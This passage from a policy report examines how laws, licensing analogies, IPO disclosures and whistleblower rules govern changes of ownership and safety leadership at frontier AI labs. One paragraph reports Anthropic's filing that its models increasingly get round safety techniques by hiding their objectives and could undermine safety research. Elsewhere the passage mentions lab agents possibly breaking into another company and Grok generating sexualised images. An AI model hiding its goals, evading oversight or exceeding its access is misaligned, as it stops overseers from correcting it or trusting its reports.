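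The statement lists the company's owners but may leave out the people who control the company. A privately held lab must name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, while a lab with a listed parent must name only holders of at least 50%. Amazon and Google would therefore have appeared in a statement from Anthropic before its stock-market listing but need not appear in one filed now. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board but has no claim on the company's profits, so it might not count as an owner under either rule. The office that runs the register can demand further information and could close this gap by asking who appoints the directors.

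That office belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services. Anyone who wants to take control of a state-chartered bank needs the department's approval. When a frontier developer is sold, the department will receive a form naming the new owner, but it can't block the sale.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 7 July, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) dates it to 6 July. Registration starts on 1 January 2027 and renews every year. The duty to have a framework starts a year after registration does. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also calls for a new statement whenever a model changes owner.

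From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, which no other US state does. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance, which is the only provision in the three state laws for checking whether a head of safety has real authority. If a lab replaced an independent head with someone who never objected, an auditor could report it, and the lab would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the audit might come almost a year after the change, and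 a bad report wouldn't force the lab to reverse it.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter deals with a company's internal organisation more directly than SB 53 does. Signatories must assign responsibility across all levels of the company for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking it. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A lab that dissolves a safety team can still comply, but it must be able to show who took over each responsibility.

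The code also helps new safety leaders learn about earlier decisions. Each revision of a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days. It must also keep its safety documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, which is longer than most safety leaders stay in their jobs. A new head of safety in 2030 could therefore read how a predecessor justified a release in 2026, including any doubts the predecessor recorded.

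The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that none of the three US states has. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under these powers.

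| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Changed framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog; AI Office gets access within 5 business days |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
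| New owner | No filing | Updated disclosure | Updated disclosure | No approval |
| New head of safety | No filing | No filing, unless the person is a listed contact | No filing; annual audit covers senior staff's authority | No approval; responsibilities must stay allocated |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

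### Federal action in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of frontier models. It invites developers to give the federal government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangements (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order states that it is not intended to create a compulsory licence or clearance for AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

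Ten days later the Commerce Department suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had just released. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled access to the models.

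The department used export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's letter cited a 2018 act that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets officials tell a company that particular exports need a licence. The suspension ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

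Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) therefore questions how voluntary the review before release is. Companies now know that officials can stop a model after launch whether or not its developer took part in the review.

The suspension shows that the federal government can act within days when it believes a model is dangerous. It also shows the problems with acting without rules written for the purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders couldn't judge the evidence or see what Anthropic had to fix. The ban on foreign employees may have kept some people who understood the models' safeguards from working on them. Export controls concern who gets access to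 a technology, so they give officials no reason to ask whether a lab's new owner is competent.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted more specific rules. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June but had not formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would require transparency and incident reports, protect whistleblowers and create a role for independent verification organisations. It would also limit state regulation for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far but judges that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption (the replacement of state law by federal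 law).

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws stand. If Congress does pre-empt them, SB 53's own terms make it yield to federal law. Davis Polk notes that the administration also threatened, in a December 2025 executive order, to sue states over AI laws it considers too burdensome. A lab could therefore change owners after the state duties have lapsed but before federal agencies have worked out how to enforce the new ones.

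### What already needs approval

None of these AI laws requires anyone to approve a new owner or a new head of safety. Some other laws do require approval of a new owner, but for reasons unrelated to how well the lab tests its models. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs the government's approval before taking more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work, and a deal completed without approval is void. In the United States, the president can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, but an American buyer would not face that review, even if it had no safety staff.

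OpenAI's agreement with California comes closer to a safety review. It gives the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control but no veto, and it binds only OpenAI. Nuclear and banking regulators have much stronger powers.

| Regulated business | New owner | New safety leader | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor | Written consent beforehand | No approval of executives; people at the controls hold personal licences | No general approval; some changes to approved safety programmes need it |
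| UK nuclear site | New licence if a different company will operate the site | No personal approval | Company must justify changes that could affect safety; regulator can halt them |
| UK bank | Approval beforehand, from a 10% stake | Approval beforehand for the chief risk officer | Update to the record of who is responsible for what |

### How a US reactor changes hands

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each commercial reactor to a named company. Its rule 10 CFR 50.80 forbids a transfer of the licence without the commission's written consent. The rule covers indirect transfers too, so a buyer can't avoid it by acquiring the parent company and leaving the licence where it is. The process has four main steps:

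1. The companies apply. They describe the buyer's finances and technical qualifications in as much detail as a first-time applicant would, including who will manage the plant and how the buyer will pay to run it and eventually dismantle it.
2. The NRC publishes a notice, and people whose interests the transfer affects can ask for a hearing.
3. NRC staff check the claims and may ask for more evidence.
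4. The commission consents if the buyer is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful. It can attach conditions, such as a guarantee of money from the parent company.

The NRC's reviews take months. The utility Exelon applied in February 2021 to turn its reactor business into a separate company, Constellation, and received consent that November. The NRC reviewed the plan even though Exelon's shareholders were to receive the new company's shares. It charges applicants for staff time, at a little over $300 an hour in recent years, but the delay usually costs a large company far more than the fee.

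A similar rule for AI would have required SpaceX to show, before it took over xAI, who would run safety at the lab and with what staff. Musk's role at both companies would not have met that requirement. SpaceX would have found it hard to meet, because so many of xAI's safety leaders had left or were about to leave. The rule would have done less about a safety leader who resigned a year later, because the NRC judges a buyer's plan at the time of the transfer and then relies on inspections and other licence conditions.

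### How a British nuclear site reorganises

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 36 covers the kind of change that OpenAI and Google made to their safety teams in 2026. The regulator introduced it around 2000, after privatisation, job cuts and the use of contractors raised doubts about whether some sites still had enough expert staff of their own.

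The condition requires the operator to keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. Operators usually start from a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills that safety depends on. When managers want to merge two teams or cut a post, they grade the proposal by how much harm it could do if planned badly. They write a justification, and send it to the ONR if the grade is high enough. The ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs the ONR's consent to resume it.

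The operator does most of the assessment, which keeps the regulator out of minor staffing decisions. The process adds paperwork and slows reorganisations, and the ONR charges fees for its inspectors' time. Its weakness is that the operator judges how serious its own proposals are, so a manager in a hurry may call a serious change minor. The ONR then has to find out through inspections or from staff.

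Under such a condition, OpenAI would have had a list of its essential safety posts before July 2026. Before dividing the preparedness work by subject, it would have had to explain who would look at all of a model's risks together. A regulator with the document could easily have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI had "disbanded" the team. Google would have had to answer its staff's objection that a team in global affairs would see less of the models it tests. Neither company would necessarily have had to abandon its plan.

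### How the UK approves a bank's managers

UK banks have had to follow the Senior Managers Regime since 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible for failures that had passed through many committees. A bank needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority or both before someone takes one of its most senior jobs, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The chief risk officer's job most resembles that of a lab's head of safety.

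The bank first checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It then submits an application with a statement of responsibilities, setting out what the person will answer for. The regulators have up to three months to decide, and may interview the candidate. They can refuse, approve for a limited time or attach conditions. If a manager leaves unexpectedly, the bank can use a stand-in for up to twelve weeks without approval. In July 2025 the regulators proposed relaxing this so that a bank would only have to apply within the twelve weeks.

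Managers remain responsible after regulators approve them. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that then failed, locking many out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was ready. His fine was much smaller than the £48.65 million that the bank itself had paid.

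The regime's drawbacks are delay, legal fees and some defensive behaviour, since a manager who may have to prove she acted reasonably will want everything in writing. Good candidates may also refuse a job that carries so much personal risk. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is modest evidence, because firms have reason to give their regulator favourable answers.

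Anyone who wants 10% or more of a UK bank's shares or votes must also get regulators' approval first. The regulators have 60 working days to assess the buyer's reputation and finances, as well as the people who would run the bank.

### Should AI labs need similar licences?

Prior approval would require someone outside the company to approve or reject a change before it takes effect. AI laws do not require this. It would also shift the burden of proof to the buyer, which would have to show that it can manage the risks before it gets control.

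Another reason to involve the state is that the people at risk aren't only a company's customers. A bank failure or a reactor accident can hurt people who never dealt with the company, and so could an attack planned with an AI model. A lab that caused a disaster might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

Still, the comparison with nuclear power fails in several ways. NRC staff can judge a buyer using decades of experience with how reactors fail and how many people it takes to run one. AI has no comparable standard for a qualified owner or head of safety. A regulator might fall back on credentials and long documents, which a rich company can produce more easily than a careful one. The requirement could also protect today's largest labs by making it expensive for smaller companies to enter the field.

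A company can also copy a model's weights to another country in hours, which is impossible with a reactor, and it could train its next model in a country with looser regulation. National licensing is therefore easier to avoid for AI than for nuclear power, but it still has some effect because a lab that wants customers in America or Europe has to deal with regulators there.

Delay is a more serious objection to licensing AI models than to licensing their developers' owners. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model, so a nine-month review of each model would overwhelm both the regulator and the company. Changes of ownership are much rarer, and large deals often wait months for merger approval anyway, so a safety review could take place at the same time. Approving a new head of safety could take even less time, especially if the rules allowed temporary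 cover.

Banking rules are therefore a better model than nuclear rules for a lab's leaders, while the nuclear industry's Licence Condition 36 is a better model for its teams. Both would let the company choose its own people and structure but require it to justify its choices. A bank can tolerate twelve weeks of temporary cover by someone without approval, but a lab could release several models in that time, so it might have to get a second approved person to sign each release while the post is vacant. Approval would also have to come with a right to stop a release, because the chief executive can overrule even a competent head of safety.

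The strongest reason for caution about licensing is that officials who can reject a lab's head of safety could reject one who criticises them, or approve one who is merely loyal. The secret letter to Anthropic in June 2026 also shows how little explanation a company's customers may get. The NRC and the UK's bank regulators work with published criteria, and with deadlines or public notices, and companies can challenge their decisions. Without similar limits, a change of government could disrupt a licensed lab's safety work as much as a change of owner can.

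## What companies must tell investors about safety

A lab that lists its shares in the United States also comes under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC reviews the prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and can ask for more detail. It doesn't judge whether the business is safe or the shares are worth their price. SpaceX and Anthropic had to state on the covers of their filings that the SEC had not approved the shares or checked the document's accuracy. Most of the new accountability comes from investors, who can sue if they lose money and the prospectus was false or incomplete.

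### What the law requires

A US prospectus contains audited accounts, describes the business, its managers and its lawsuits, and explains the main risks of buying the shares. The company doesn't have to say how likely each risk is.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion faces a 2% chance of a ban that would cost it $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, and most investors would want to know about the risk. If the lab's chatbot instead injured 30 people and the settlements cost $20 million, the company could reasonably call the loss immaterial.

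Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the filing contains a material false statement, or leaves out a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This gives the directors and banks a strong reason to ask a lab awkward questions before it lists. Buyers can recover only what they lost on the shares, up to the offering price.

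After the listing, investors mostly have to rely on a general anti-fraud rule, which requires them to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company's silence breaks this rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

A listed company also files an annual report and shorter reports during the year. It must report some events on the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days. The list of these events covers changes of ownership much better than changes to safety work.

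| Event at a listed lab | Prompt report required? |
|---|---|
| Someone else takes control of the company | Yes |
| The chief executive or a director leaves | Yes |
| The head of safety leaves | Only if that person is also a director or one of the few top executives the rule covers |
| Managers merge or close a safety team | No specific duty |
| The company weakens its safety framework | No specific duty, though California requires large developers to publish material changes |
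| Hackers steal a model's weights | Yes, once the company decides that the theft is material |
| The lab's agents break into another company | Probably not under the cybersecurity rule, which concerns the company's own systems and data |

A company might still have to disclose any of these events in its next regular report if the event is material. But a lab's problems are less likely to be material once a much larger company owns it. The loss of xAI's last safety lead might hardly affect the value of SpaceX, though it would have mattered a great deal to someone buying shares in xAI alone.

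### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, four months after it absorbed xAI, and raised $75 billion. In the 1 June version of its filing, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode give users more flexibility and control but carry "heightened risks", including non-consensual or exploitative imagery.

SpaceX also disclosed that regulators and law enforcement were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make such images, some of them showing children in sexualised contexts. It faced proposed class actions over the same allegations. It warned that regulators could impose penalties including "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry in February into how Grok uses Europeans' personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission was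 asking several companies how they test chatbots that act as companions to children. Apple and Google could also remove the apps from their stores.

Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), based on an earlier draft of the filing, noted that it was unclear whether such a ban would affect only xAI or all of SpaceX. SpaceX's filing describes a precedent that suggests action against xAI could also affect the rest of the company. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's local assets over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. Since the merger, managers in the satellite business have had a financial reason to care what Grok produces.

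These warnings are some of the best evidence that a listing makes a company more candid. During the scandal, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to Reuters. SpaceX's lawyers, writing for people who could sue, neither repeated that reassurance nor admitted the allegations. They added a general disclaimer that past events appear in the risk section "by way of example only", but this may not help much in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing privacy failures as a possibility after the company had already found one.

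Disclosing a risk doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. In April, while SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating sexualised images of actors and pop stars.

### The litigation reserve and the larger AI risks

SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). The summary links the money to Grok's explicit images but gives no breakdown. SpaceX also reports disputes over intellectual property, employment, personal injury and other matters, so the reserve may cover much more than the images. Under US accounting rules, a company sets money aside when a loss is probable and the amount can be estimated. A new lawsuit with an unpredictable outcome may therefore add nothing to the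 reserve, even if the harm is serious.

SpaceX's main risk factor on AI regulation covers deepfakes, bias, flattery, "AI deception", privacy and copyright. It doesn't discuss weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, two of the catastrophic risks in xAI's safety framework. SpaceX mentions the theft of model weights in its risk factor on computer security, but it treats the weights as valuable intellectual property, whereas the greater concern for the public is what a thief could do with the model.

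SpaceX also lists safety laws among its risks. It names California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's AI Act, and warns that such rules could delay or halt new systems or force it to drop "less constrained modes". A rule that protected people from Grok's images could therefore be a risk to SpaceX's shareholders.

### What investors asked SpaceX to disclose

On 19 May, before the listing, a group of former AI lab employees and the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards published a letter to investors about what they called "unpriced risks" at xAI. They argued that xAI's poor safety record could affect the value of the combined company, and wanted SpaceX to disclose how it governs safety. Encode also signed the letter. Neither SpaceX nor xAI responded immediately. SpaceX later raised the full $75 billion it had reportedly hoped for, so the letter doesn't seem to have put many investors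 off.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, made a more technical complaint to the SEC on 16 June, four days after the listing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC objected because SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left after the merger, or that Musk had said in March that xAI was being rebuilt. SOC held no SpaceX shares and had already criticised the company's governance and accounting.

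SpaceX's risk factor on recruitment warns that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" as it expands its AI business. SpaceX also told investors that integrating acquired businesses "is inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", and that personnel changes and reorganisations in AI were continuing. An investor who read only these passages could easily assume the turnover was ordinary. SpaceX could answer that investors already knew, because newspapers had covered the departures and Musk's post was public. That is a reasonable legal defence, but a prospectus is supposed to give investors this information so that they don't have to search for it.

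SOC also complained that SpaceX did not discuss testing xAI's assets for impairment. An asset is impaired when the company can no longer expect to recover the value recorded in its accounts. A company that records a business at $10 billion and then finds it is worth $6 billion has to report a $4 billion loss. SOC argued that the departure of xAI's founders and Musk's admission could have justified a test.

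This objection is weaker than it looks. SpaceX says Musk already controlled both companies, so it combined their accounts as if they had always been together. US accounting rules normally keep the old book values in such a merger, so SpaceX would not have recorded xAI's $250 billion price as an asset that it might later have to write down. SpaceX also made about $20 billion of capital investments in AI between January 2025 and March 2026, and data centres don't lose their value when researchers resign. An impairment test might well have found nothing to write down, but it was still fair for SOC to ask whether anyone at SpaceX had considered doing one.

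The SEC declined to comment, and SpaceX did not immediately reply. SOC said it was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the filing, which would show whether officials had asked about impairment. Neither the SEC nor SpaceX appears to have answered SOC publicly since.

Other critics asked who could enforce the disclosure rules. The New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* describes pension funds' objections to SpaceX's reported plans to require arbitration and limit shareholder lawsuits. Arbitration replaces a public trial with a private hearing, and companies often use it to prevent class actions, in which many investors with small losses share the cost of a case. Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, said the plans would leave shareholders "with virtually no recourse". The Council of Institutional Investors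 (CII, 2026) also told SpaceX that buyers of its ordinary shares would have little or no voice. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC on 10 June to delay the offering (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO*, 2026), but trading began two days later.

### Anthropic warns its shareholders about extinction

Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It fills 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX's (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

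Anthropic's S-1 filing lists some unusual risk factors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its own staff share this concern. Anthropic also warns that its models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

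Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's use of its own models, which write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". These disclosures help readers judge whether the company's safety tests will keep working.

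Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic is right, victims might depend on whatever money the company had left.

Anthropic also lists as a risk factor its dispute with the Department of War, which it says could damage its reputation and drive away customers however the case ends. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. As with SpaceX and the AI laws, the prospectus lists a limit meant to protect the public as a possible cost to shareholders.

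Mowshowitz still finds the filing too mild. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down how much it would pay for safety. He also thinks the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and he reads the filing as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A reader worried about loss of control might consider that plan the largest risk in the document.

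The warnings did not deter investors. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would offer 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the company less because its directors must also consider the public benefit. Even if some did, there was enough demand from others for Anthropic to increase both the size and the price of the offering.

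Axios also expected OpenAI to publish its own filing before Anthropic set a price. OpenAI does not appear to have done so by early December, although a company can submit a draft to the SEC confidentially and publish it shortly before marketing the shares. An OpenAI prospectus would be especially informative if it explained how the company's Safety and Security Committee uses its power to halt a release.

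### Candour and the pressure to release

The State of AI argues for candour by noting that existential risk used to be "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". Warning about the danger helped Anthropic present itself as the careful lab. In a prospectus, the company can be held liable for what it tells potential investors.

But liability also gives a company good reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of because, as Reuters notes, risk factors help to protect it against later claims. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had already parodied the result in September, with a warning that the company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". Such general warnings are weak evidence of what managers believe. Anthropic's doubts about measuring alignment are better evidence of candour, because they are specific and could make customers trust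 its safety claims less.

Liability may also make staff less candid with each other. A memo in which a tester calls a model unsafe could become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to discuss such concerns by phone. A later head of safety would then find fewer written explanations of past decisions.

Listing may add pressure to release models, because shareholders compare results every few months and a withheld model earns nothing from customers. Anthropic also has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, but it made them before the listing. The sale of shares brought in about $79 billion before fees, so Anthropic can afford a delay more easily than a company that needs next month's revenue to pay its suppliers.

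Anthropic's six-week pause, which Amodei announced eleven days after trading began, shows that a listed lab can still delay voluntarily. It is the first such evidence from a listed lab that had built its reputation on safety. But the pause was short and investors approved of it. A year-long pause would be a harder test if competitors took the lab's customers and its share price fell.

Even a completely honest prospectus would protect investors but not the public. A woman whom Grok undressed in a photograph has no claim under securities law unless she also bought shares and lost money on them. She has to rely on other laws, as do people living near a laboratory that someone attacked with an AI model's help. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to the public. He traces the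 prospectus to the railway manias and wants AI companies to publish a second one about those risks.

California's transparency reports already do a small part of that job, but the penalty for a false statement in one is at most $1 million per violation. If Anthropic had materially misled buyers in its offering and the shares had become worthless, the buyers could in theory have claimed back the full $81 billion.

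## Employees who raise safety concerns

A lab faces no consequences for a false statement in a transparency report unless somebody discovers it, and the person best placed to do so is usually an employee, such as a tester who knows which results the company left out. This knowledge is most valuable during a transition, because a buyer's directors may not know what the lab promised, and a new head of safety may not know that the last one was still waiting for a fix. An employee who worked at the lab before and after the change can check whether it still does what it promised.

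### Why insiders keep quiet

Lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism reveals no secret. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

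In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws protect people who report violations, and many of the risks they feared came from legal activity.

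Employees who have signed nothing unusual may also keep quiet to protect their shares. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own property, only after a set period. A takeover puts more money at risk, since some contracts bring vesting forward when a company is sold, and buyers often promise bonuses to staff who stay for a year or two. A tester who reports a serious problem the week before a deal closes may risk her colleagues' money as well as her own. She has less to lose after the payout, but by then the buyer has taken over.

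A reorganisation makes it easier for a company to explain the dismissal of an employee who raised safety concerns. When xAI reorganised in February 2026, for example, Elon Musk did not say whom the company had dismissed. If a manager had used those cuts to remove someone who complained about safety, the dismissal would have looked much like the others.

### Where a report can go

Suppose a large company takes over a California lab, and the new managers cancel a weapons test that the lab's safety framework requires. A tester responsible for the test raises an objection with her manager, who tells her to drop it.

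California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. After a takeover, the buyer may have appointed all of those directors. They may decide not to act on a report, but it would be hard for them to claim later that they hadn't been told about it.

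She can also go directly to California's attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. The attorney general could sue the lab for breaking its own framework. If the new managers had rewritten the framework first, the cancellation would be legal, even though the danger might be just as great. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case.

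Officials who receive a report also need the expertise to assess it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the attorney general's office would have to test a claim that a model could help make bioweapons, and that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. If American officials lack enough expertise, US insiders might take their concerns to European officials instead.

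If the lab dismisses the tester, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the lab helps her a great deal, because the lab holds most of the documents about its own motives. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing to do so would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

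| Who hears the concern | What they can do | Does SB 53 protect a report to them? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a safety colleague with authority to investigate | Fix the problem or take it higher | Yes |
| The anonymous channel at a large developer | Investigate, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors | Yes, if the report meets the law's standard of belief |
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Investigate; the attorney general can sue over violations | Yes |
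| An outside evaluator | Advise the lab or publish, depending on its agreement | Not listed |
| A journalist | Publish | Not listed |

If the lab is listed and she believes it misled investors about the test, she can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In larger cases, the commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. All other employees may report violations, including of SB 53, under an older California law. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore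 report that a published claim about testing was false, but she would have less protection if she reported a danger that involved no violation of the law.

It is unclear how many people are covered, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that the definition of a critical safety incident includes some thefts of model weights, so everyone who works on information security might qualify. On a narrow reading, only specialists in catastrophic risk would qualify.

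Because the definition depends on a person's responsibilities, a reorganisation could change who is covered. If managers moved the tester to a product team, she could still report violations but might lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law. In a licence-and-hire deal, she might move to a company that has no duty to investigate her old lab. The law forbids a frontier developer to retaliate, but doesn't specify what happens if her new employer dismisses her for reporting her old one.

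SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a fall in share value doesn't count as damage. LawAI observes that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, and that few employees could calculate the likely harm from a new kind of model. New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. A covered employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break into Hugging Face would have struggled to show that 50 people could be hurt.

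The anonymous channel also has a weakness, because a covered employee can use it in good faith but needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. If her suspicion was poorly founded and someone identified her, she might have no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel correctly.

Companies have to tell covered employees about their rights by posting a notice at work or writing to them every year. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, advise developers that they may also need to rewrite confidentiality and employment agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent these disclosures, so a clause like the one Kokotajlo refused could no longer stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, though it might still discourage her from talking to a newspaper.

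### Who falls outside it

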